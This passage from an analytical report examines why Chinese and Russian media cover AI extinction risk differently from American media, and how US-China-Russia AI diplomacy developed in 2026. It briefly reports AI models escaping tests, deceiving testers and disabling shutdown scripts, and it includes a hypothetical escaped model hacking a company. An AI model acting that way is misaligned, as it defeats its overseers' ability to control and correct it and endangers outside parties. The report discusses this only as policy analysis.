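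President Trump is a bigger problem for the explanation. He believes that the United States is winning, yet he rejected a slowdown as firmly as Beijing did, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who is ahead and cares only about relative position should welcome a freeze. Governments that think they are in a race seem to resist slowing down whether they are ahead or behind. Their position mainly affects the argument they use. Trump fears that the United States would lose its lead, while the *Global Times* suspects that the call for a slowdown is a plot to preserve that lead.

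Individuals reason the same way. Liu expects AI to write his kind of code as well as he does within six months to a year. He carries on because other companies would build the models anyway and end his career just the same. Coxon described his former colleagues at Anthropic, on the other side of the race, in much the same way.

Eric Xu of Huawei offered a different version of the argument, based on Chinese developers' inexperience with the danger rather than their suspicion. In Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he suggested that American companies with massive computing power may perceive risks that Chinese ones cannot, and that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they "could also feel the risks". Lin heard something similar from Chinese engineers and safety specialists, who knew about the existential risks but considered loss of control an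 American problem for now.

Xu's company, Huawei, would benefit from his advice because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models. In the United States, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to Huawei's American counterparts, also opposed the calls for restraint. Both men's companies sell the equipment that faster development requires, which may explain their views better than nationality does.

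Xu's claim is also becoming outdated. According to Thorbecke, a recent DeepSeek paper co-written by Liang warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", and Kimi K3 has already escaped from a test. If China is calm because of inexperience, incidents like these should gradually end that calm.

### A shortage of local whistleblowers

Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Amodei all worked for the same American company. In September, an editor in Moscow or Shanghai could take a frightening quotation from X or an American news site within minutes. The *Global Times*, for example, took its report on Coxon from Axios.

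Some statistical evidence suggests that foreign coverage influences Chinese journalists. *Buzz Across Borders* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2025) compared the volume of discussion about ChatGPT over time in four collections: 30,061 Chinese news items, 226,374 Chinese social-media posts, 71,457 items from global English-language news and 807,508 posts from global social media. It found that each of the other three significantly influenced the amount of Chinese news about ChatGPT. Commercial outlets published most of the Chinese coverage and often relied on the same few sources.

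The word "influenced" may be too strong, because American coverage can appear to predict Chinese coverage without affecting it. If OpenAI releases a model on Monday, *The New York Times* covers it that day and a Shanghai website covers it on Tuesday, this pattern will appear even if the Shanghai editor never reads *The New York Times*. Chen and colleagues also found that Chinese outlets were interested in different topics from global ones, so foreign news may affect how much Chinese outlets write more than what they write about. The study is also about a popular American product, not about extinction.

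The availability of local sources explains Russian coverage better than Chinese coverage. Russia has no frontier AI laboratory whose staff could resign in alarm, so a Russian newspaper that wants to quote an insider has to quote a foreign one. China has frontier laboratories, as well as scientists such as Zeng who have warned of extinction for years. Chinese editors could have written about these scientists or the new official risk framework in September, but the full Chinese articles on Coxon used only American warnings.

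Chinese outlets may have chosen to cover Americans because a resignation is more dramatic than a standards document, or because a story about reckless American companies is safer to print. Their reporters may also miss local work if they search for it using the American term. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate how far along China is with recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

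Who will talk to journalists also depends partly on political control. If Wang is right that Chinese technology leaders have learned to keep quiet, Chinese newspapers quote American insiders because Chinese insiders won't talk. In a small sign of this, a Chinese software entrepreneur whom Lin interviewed about AI risk insisted on anonymity because the topic was sensitive.

### Growth, fiction and philosophy

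Many Chinese people became much richer in the same decades that they acquired smartphones, online payments and high-speed trains, so they could reasonably expect the next technology to help too. Lin reports that most people in China see AI as they saw earlier digital technologies, as something that makes life easier and creates jobs. People use the chatbot Doubao for medical advice so often that they call it "Doctor Doubao". But Lin also describes a steady stream of state propaganda about AI, so the optimism could come from experience, propaganda or both.

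Russia fits this explanation poorly. Its economy has grown far more slowly than China's since the early 2010s, yet Russians also expect more good from AI than Americans do. Chinese people's experience of technology hasn't always been good either. The 23 influential Chinese investigations that Sixth Tone describes were generally sceptical of AI or even hostile to it.

Those investigations do suggest that experience affects which dangers journalists look for. Chinese reporters concentrated on daily life, while American investigative reporters wrote more about discrimination. For example, ProPublica found in 2016 that software for predicting crime was biased against Black people. Many of the Chinese stories were about new versions of old problems such as overwork. The reporter who wrote the famous article on delivery riders began by investigating their road accidents and only later came across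 the algorithms. But nobody has experienced human extinction, so these investigations are much weaker evidence about why journalists do or don't write about it.

Claims about national culture have even less evidence behind them. A summary labelled as AI-generated, above Lily Kuo's article in The Straits Times, says that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature and not as a destructive force. The summary would be very weak evidence for a claim about how 1.4 billion people see AI.

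Chinese and Russian audiences know stories about catastrophe. China's most famous science-fiction novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, begins a trilogy about the possible destruction of humanity. In the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974), robots set out to make people happy by removing their emotions, a clear example of misalignment. These works make it hard to argue that fear of dangerous machines is foreign to either country, though they don't prove that fiction has no influence on opinion.

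Zhang offers a more specific cultural explanation. She argues that political analysts in Beijing have long been used to a conspiratorial worldview that goes back to the Maoist decades, and that they look for a coordinated plot against China where Americans may simply believe what they say. When she explained Amodei's views to a Chinese acquaintance at a conference in Seoul, he couldn't believe that there was nothing more to them. But suspicion of Amodei doesn't need a specifically Chinese cause, because many Americans also look for hidden motives. Trump called the extinction fears a "hoax", and left-wing critics say companies use them for marketing.

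### Same language, different governments

The best way to separate the effects of culture from those of political control is to compare media that share a language but not a government. Taiwan's press writes in Chinese, and the Communist Party doesn't control it. In the master's thesis *當ChatGPT強勢來襲* ("When ChatGPT Took Center Stage"), Kung (2026) analysed 988 articles on generative AI from four Taiwanese outlets and found a mixture of technological optimism and national pride, which Kung connects with Taiwan's central place in chipmaking.

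The Taiwanese coverage in Kung's thesis sounds much like mainland coverage, so a press can evidently celebrate AI as a national achievement without a propaganda department. Mainland newspapers may still be less free to choose that optimism, since two newspapers can print the same headline for different reasons. Kung studied generative AI in general, with risks such as false information and job losses, so the thesis can't show whether Taiwanese readers hear more about extinction than mainland readers do.

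Hong Kong and mainland outlets both covered Xu's remarks of 17 September, which allows a direct comparison. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* reported them the same day under the label "AI crisis" (translated) and began with researchers' warnings that AI threatens human survival. On 7 October IT Home, a mainland technology site, ran a headline that China's weaker models needed to speed up. It described a "wave of panic" (translated) in the AI industry without explaining what people were afraid of, then quoted Huang's claim that nobody in China talks about an AI doomsday, which Chinese headlines from the previous month disprove.

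One would expect political control to produce this contrast, but the comparison covers only two articles. IT Home published its version almost three weeks later, for technology enthusiasts who probably already knew about the warnings. Other mainland outlets had put extinction in their headlines. Hong Kong has also been a poor example of a free press since the 2020 national security law.

Singapore's Chinese-language newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* would provide another comparison, although Singapore's government has more influence over the press than Taiwan's does. No known study examines how the newspaper covers catastrophic AI risk.

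A natural way to test explanations of Russian coverage is to compare exile outlets such as Meduza with domestic ones such as Lenta.ru. If censorship keeps domestic journalists from writing about losing control of AI, exile outlets should cover it more. If both depend on American sources, they should publish similar stories at about the same time. No known study has made this comparison. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because exile journalists live abroad, read different newspapers and have small staffs busy covering the war.

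Domestic Russian outlets put Coxon's warning in their headlines within a day, so a general ban on discussing AI risks is very unlikely. Comparing their coverage of military AI with that of Meduza, which is based in Riga, would reveal more. A journalist in Moscow would risk prosecution for writing that Russian autonomous drones might escape human control, but a journalist in Riga would not.

Russian state media also repeat complaints from China. On 17 September, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) passed on the *Global Times*' criticism of Amodei to English-speaking readers. Russian state media therefore do have non-American sources on AI, though this one was another country's state newspaper.

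### What fits Russia and what fits China

The simplest explanation for how the Russian press covers human extinction is the sources available to it. Russian outlets print American warnings quickly and have few comparable insiders at home. The race to develop AI explains more of what Putin says, since he wants Russia to catch up and opposes "excessive prohibitions". Political control may well matter for military AI, but nobody has yet shown that it changes what Russian media write about extinction.

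In China, political control best explains the missing passages about the Party and the lack of independent campaigns. The AI race best explains why the *Global Times* reported Coxon's fears calmly and then attacked Amodei's remedy. Decades of economic growth probably contribute to the general optimism, though propaganda may also account for some of it. Little good evidence supports an explanation based on Chinese philosophy or fiction.

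It is still unclear why employees of Chinese AI companies so rarely warn the public themselves. They may be afraid of the authorities, as Wang's argument implies, or their models may not have frightened them yet, as Xu suggests. Some may agree with Liu that American control of AI is the greater danger. If Xu is right, they should begin to speak up as Chinese models improve, but if Wang is right, many will become more worried and say so only in private.

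## What do the differences mean for agreements on frontier AI?

The United States and China have agreed several times since 2023 to work together on the dangers of AI. Neither has published much about what it would have to do, and the two governments often describe the same meeting differently. Russia has played almost no part in these efforts.

### From Bletchley to the White House

China and the United States, but not Russia, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They accepted that many of AI's risks are "inherently international in nature" but didn't promise to limit their own AI. Later that month President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in San Francisco, and Fudan University in Shanghai traces the two governments' dialogue on AI to that meeting. In November 2024 the two leaders agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, a narrow promise but one that makes clear what would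 break it.

The May 2026 agreement on guardrails was much vaguer. The Beijing summit produced no joint statement or signed agreements, according to *Much Ado About Nothing* from HIIA, a Hungarian foreign policy institute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said the main purpose was to keep the models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals, according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that when a Fox News interviewer asked Trump about guardrails to stop AI going "crazy", he replied that he and Xi had talked about it.

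China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later that the two governments would hold a dialogue. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun speaks of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but doesn't mention guardrails or non-state actors.

After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to report. Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks doesn't mention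 the channel. In that account, Xi wanted the two countries to continue their dialogue, prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control.

The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". When asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the American wording" (translated), then used "artificial intelligence" in its next sentence, Sina News reported. The new name could cause confusion because Trump uses it for AI in general, while researchers use it only for AI far beyond human ability. If a channel for superintelligence incidents followed the researchers' definition, there might be no incidents to report for years.

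Two days later a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its position on AI governance. The reporter said China had long favoured a broad approach, with ethical rules and human control, while the United States wanted only safety measures and warnings between particular parties, and the new arrangement looked closer to the American approach. Guo didn't answer directly. He said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. The Chinese-language site of Sputnik, the Russian state outlet, printed both the question and the answer. The Xinhua text that a Chinese business site carried had only the answer, so its readers didn't see the suggestion that China was changing its position.

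### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no military agreement. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua also reported that Trump hoped for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (translated).

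| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments on AI's development and governance |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | More dialogue, no misuse, human control of AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Guarding against *anquan* risks, human control of AI |

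The two accounts of Shenzhen are compatible, since keeping all AI under human control includes keeping military AI under human control. But Xi's phrase is broad enough that he had used almost the same words in July, in a speech that wasn't about weapons. The published accounts don't show whether the leaders agreed on something specific and Chinese officials preferred not to publicise a military promise, or whether Xi repeated his usual formula and the Americans took it as a promise.

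Bessent's description is ambiguous too. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Many warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. These guns would break the first version of the promise but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

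The word "guardrails" also reappears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reports that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. This financial news site is a weak source for a diplomatic agreement, and the phrase doesn't appear in Xinhua's account. On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, according to Moneycontrol's *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin at APEC* (2026). Given how he uses the word "superintelligence", he was probably rejecting global rules for all AI.

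### The three-way declaration

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi that day for the first meeting of all three leaders. Xinhua's text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists four goals: reforming the United Nations, increasing supplies of refined oil products, stopping the International Criminal Court from abusing its jurisdiction, and holding a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It doesn't mention AI.

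Putin said afterwards that they had discussed it. According to RT, he said that "on the whole everyone agreed" (translated) to pay attention to certain uses of AI, so as to prevent any threats to *bezopasnost*. He didn't name the uses. RT went further in its headline than the quotation did, saying that Putin had called *bezopasnost* the main condition for developing AI.

RIA Novosti reported that the Kremlin had published the declaration. The United States had not released it by that evening, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Putin's remark is evidence that AI came up, but weak evidence of an agreement, because the three leaders could easily have added a fifth point to the declaration if they had agreed on anything definite about AI.

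### How could public discussion affect a deal?

Governments can sign an agreement without consulting their newspapers. Public discussion may still influence what they ask for and how long the agreement lasts.

Negotiators first need to describe the danger in similar terms. If one delegation wants to stop AI from escaping control and the other wants to stop it from spreading rumours, they will propose different inspections of different companies. They don't need to have the same priorities, though, because they can support the same measure if it guards against what each of them fears most.

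Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability*, argues that each leader's political strength at home will limit how effective their deals can be. In a Quinnipiac poll, most Americans said they were concerned about AI and human survival, so a president who wanted a strict agreement could probably find support for it. But a formal treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and a new president can quickly drop anything less formal, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. Xi faces no election, and no independent Chinese group can campaign for a treaty or complain if he ignores one.

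Each government must also guess what the other will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 3 if both countries slow down, 2 if it races while the other slows down, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. If it thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, then

slowing down is worth 3*p*

racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Slowing down is better only if *p*, the probability that the other country also slows down, is above one half. An American official who has read that nobody in China worries about AI might put *p* at 0.3 and choose to race, because racing then gives an expected 1.3 points and slowing down gives 0.9. A Chinese official who thinks American warnings are a trick might do the same. Both countries would then get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. More accurate news about each other might have prevented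 this.

Better news coverage would not help if each government most wanted to race while the other slowed down. If that outcome were worth 4 points, racing would be worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from slowing down. A government with those preferences would race even if it were certain that the other was frightened. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he thinks this way. Inspections could still change the calculation by making it harder to race in secret.

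Finally, the two sides may sign the same words and mean different things by them. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) reports that in May the White House adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability" for the relationship between the two countries. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), notes that the two governments define the phrase differently and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". A vague phrase can set a friendly tone for a summit, but it works much less well as a duty to report accidents, because someone has to decide whether a particular accident must be reported.

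### What would "AI safety cooperation" commit each government to?

A hypothetical agreement between the three governments reads, "The parties will cooperate on AI safety and inform one another of serious incidents." The Chinese text uses *anquan* for "safety" and the Russian text uses *bezopasnost*. The table's answers for four possible events are inferred from what each government has already said about AI, since no government has published such a list.

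| Event | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes from a test and hacks a foreign company | Covered, if it threatens national security | Covered | Probably covered, as a cyberattack |
| Terrorists use a model to design a virus | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| A foreign chatbot spreads a rumour about the country's leaders | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
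| An American company cuts off its foreign customers | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

All three could carry out the first two lines. On the third, Chinese officials might ask Washington to act on what an American chatbot had told users about Xinjiang. That would fit how China's own content standard uses *anquan*, but the American government would see it as a request for censorship. On the fourth, Putin could say that the United States had broken its word by pressing the button he warned about, while American officials would say they were enforcing sanctions. China could make a similar complaint about chips. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting.

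A longer text could avoid much of this trouble by describing events instead of using the word "safety". For example, the parties might promise to report within 24 hours any AI system that enters computers outside its test without permission. Chinese, Russian and American engineers would understand that promise in much the same way.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar proposal from the July conference in Shanghai. Its supporters wanted a common list of incident types, a standard report form and agreed thresholds for urgency, while each country kept its own laws. Their precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their disagreement over communism, set rules on signals and distances to stop their warships from colliding or provoking each other. Software is harder to monitor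 than ships, however, because a government may not know that a foreign laboratory has lost control of a model, whereas a captain can see that another ship has come too close.

### How promising are the signals from China?

The most optimistic collection of evidence is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a three-page memo from July 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, lists statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists, and argues that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017.

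Chinese officials have publicly warned about losing control of AI and about reckless competition between countries. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Xi's July speech called for constantly better measures "to forestall loss of control".

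But the memo shows less agreement than its length suggests. Seven of its 12 entries concern officials or official documents. The other five concern scholars and the China AI Safety and Development Association, and Zeng Yi features in four of them. The quotations about extinction and existential risk all come from the scholars. The memo also collects only encouraging statements. It omits Party writers who dismiss panic about AI, and it doesn't explain how China would respond to a proposal to slow down, though Beijing rejected one in September.

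MIRI's evidence also suggests that countries disagree about where to negotiate. Ding and the foreign ministry both want talks under the United Nations. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied to that idea in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Even if China's statements are sincere, they may not lead to an agreement, partly because the United States rejects the kind of agreement they describe.

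American negotiators may be able to assume that their Chinese counterparts already know the Western arguments about how AI might cause a catastrophe. Duff's 61 Chinese sources on four Western essays are some evidence for this, since many Chinese readers evidently had access to the arguments. But most of those readers followed technology, and they may not have included diplomats. China's own risk framework is better evidence of what officials know, because it describes models that deceive testers and disable shutdown scripts.

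Even so, familiarity with the arguments has limits. Lin's Chinese engineers knew them and still considered loss of control an American problem. Other readers know an incomplete version, such as AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027", which left out the race between the United States and China. That race is the best reason for the two governments to make a deal, so an American negotiator would be wise to explain it even to counterparts who seem to know the arguments.

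Negotiators have to deal with the Chinese government whatever the public thinks, so Yaqiu Wang's warning against mistaking Beijing's priorities for China's is no reason to refuse talks. The warning matters more for enforcing an agreement. If an American laboratory broke the rules, an employee might resign and tell the newspapers, as Jacob Coxon did. Doing the same in China would be much riskier, so the United States could rely less on leaks than China could. An agreement would need inspections or technical monitoring to compensate.

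The warning also applies to Washington, in a milder form. American officials oppose a slowdown, although polls show that many Americans think AI is advancing too fast. Chinese negotiators would also be wrong to assume that the administration's priorities are the country's, and the next election could bring in an administration with different ones.

### Should the two countries start with misuse?

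Alvin Wang Graylin, who helped write the Asia Society's reports from Shanghai, thinks proposals about losing control of AI are unlikely to make much progress in Beijing. His contacts close to Chinese regulators understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information. He recommends starting with criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

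His co-author Paul Triolo, by contrast, left the same conference thinking that Chinese attention to loss of control was growing and that Xi's remarks on safety were groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to him that the remarks "could have been written by me". The two may have met different people, since Graylin described regulators and companies while Triolo wrote mostly about research institutes. The third version of the risk framework and the *Qiushi* article on human survival, both published after the conference, support Triolo's view. Neither forces a company to do anything, so Graylin could still be right about what Chinese regulators would agree to enforce.

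Misuse is an attractive place to start because both governments already name it as a risk, but on cyberattacks each suspects the other more than it suspects any criminal gang. Bessent spoke of non-state actors in May, and Chen Yixin's September essay warned of AI-assisted hacking. But Chen also named two American models as dangers. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he praised the Shenzhen agreement, and said the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The two governments could cooperate against criminals who attack hospitals, but they are unlikely to tell each other about the weaknesses their own spies use.

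An agreement on biological weapons looks more promising, since a virus that terrorists designed with AI would threaten both countries. But Graylin also found that biological and chemical misuse gets little attention in China. A deal would affect Chinese companies' business, too. Many of them publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and alter it. Nobody can reliably keep such a model from non-state actors after its release. An effective agreement might therefore require Chinese companies to withhold their most capable models, but Xi has made openness central to his AI policy. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, so it may be more flexible than his speeches suggest.

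The Hugging Face break-in shows how cooperation on misuse could also help with loss of control. According to Kristy Loke, who co-wrote the Shanghai reports, a proprietary American model refused to help with the defence, so defenders used the Chinese model GLM-5.2. When an attack begins, the victim may not know whether a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped AI is behind it. An emergency channel would be useful in all three cases, and governments could set one up without first agreeing on which they fear most.

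Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Several argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power will spend less of it on testing, though they have an interest in saying so. Graylin suggests removing a few less sensitive Chinese companies from American blacklists as a reversible trial. He admits that critics would see this as giving away real capabilities in return for goodwill. He also thinks the United States lacks the officials to carry out such an arrangement and the political support to sustain it.

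### Is Russia needed?

Russia has no frontier laboratory, so the United States and China could limit the most capable models without it, at least for a while. If Herman Gref is right that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about six months, Russian developers with enough chips could catch up halfway through a one-year Chinese freeze. The gap may be larger, since Gref has reason to understate it, but a long freeze would still eventually have to include Russia and other countries that could catch up.

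Any agreement on AI and nuclear weapons needs to include Russia. According to AP, Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 warheads each, and China has more than 600. The promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024 doesn't bind Russia, and New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American arsenals, expired in February 2026. The nuclear dialogue in the Shenzhen declaration would be a natural place to ask all three countries to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. A wider agreement on military AI would also achieve little without Russia, which is fighting a large war, and Putin would have to accept limits on weapons that his army is using.

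Russia matters to a channel for reporting escaped models more as a possible victim, or a place from which criminals operate, than as a developer. The United States and China could build the channel first and let other countries join once the two had agreed on what to report.

Russia's easiest way into AI diplomacy is through China. Russia is reportedly a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries set up in Shanghai in July. The organisation concentrates on training and infrastructure for developing countries, and no major Western democracy joined, including the United States. Russia is also excluded from the ongoing American-Chinese dialogue. All three countries belong to the United Nations, which held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July, but the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI.
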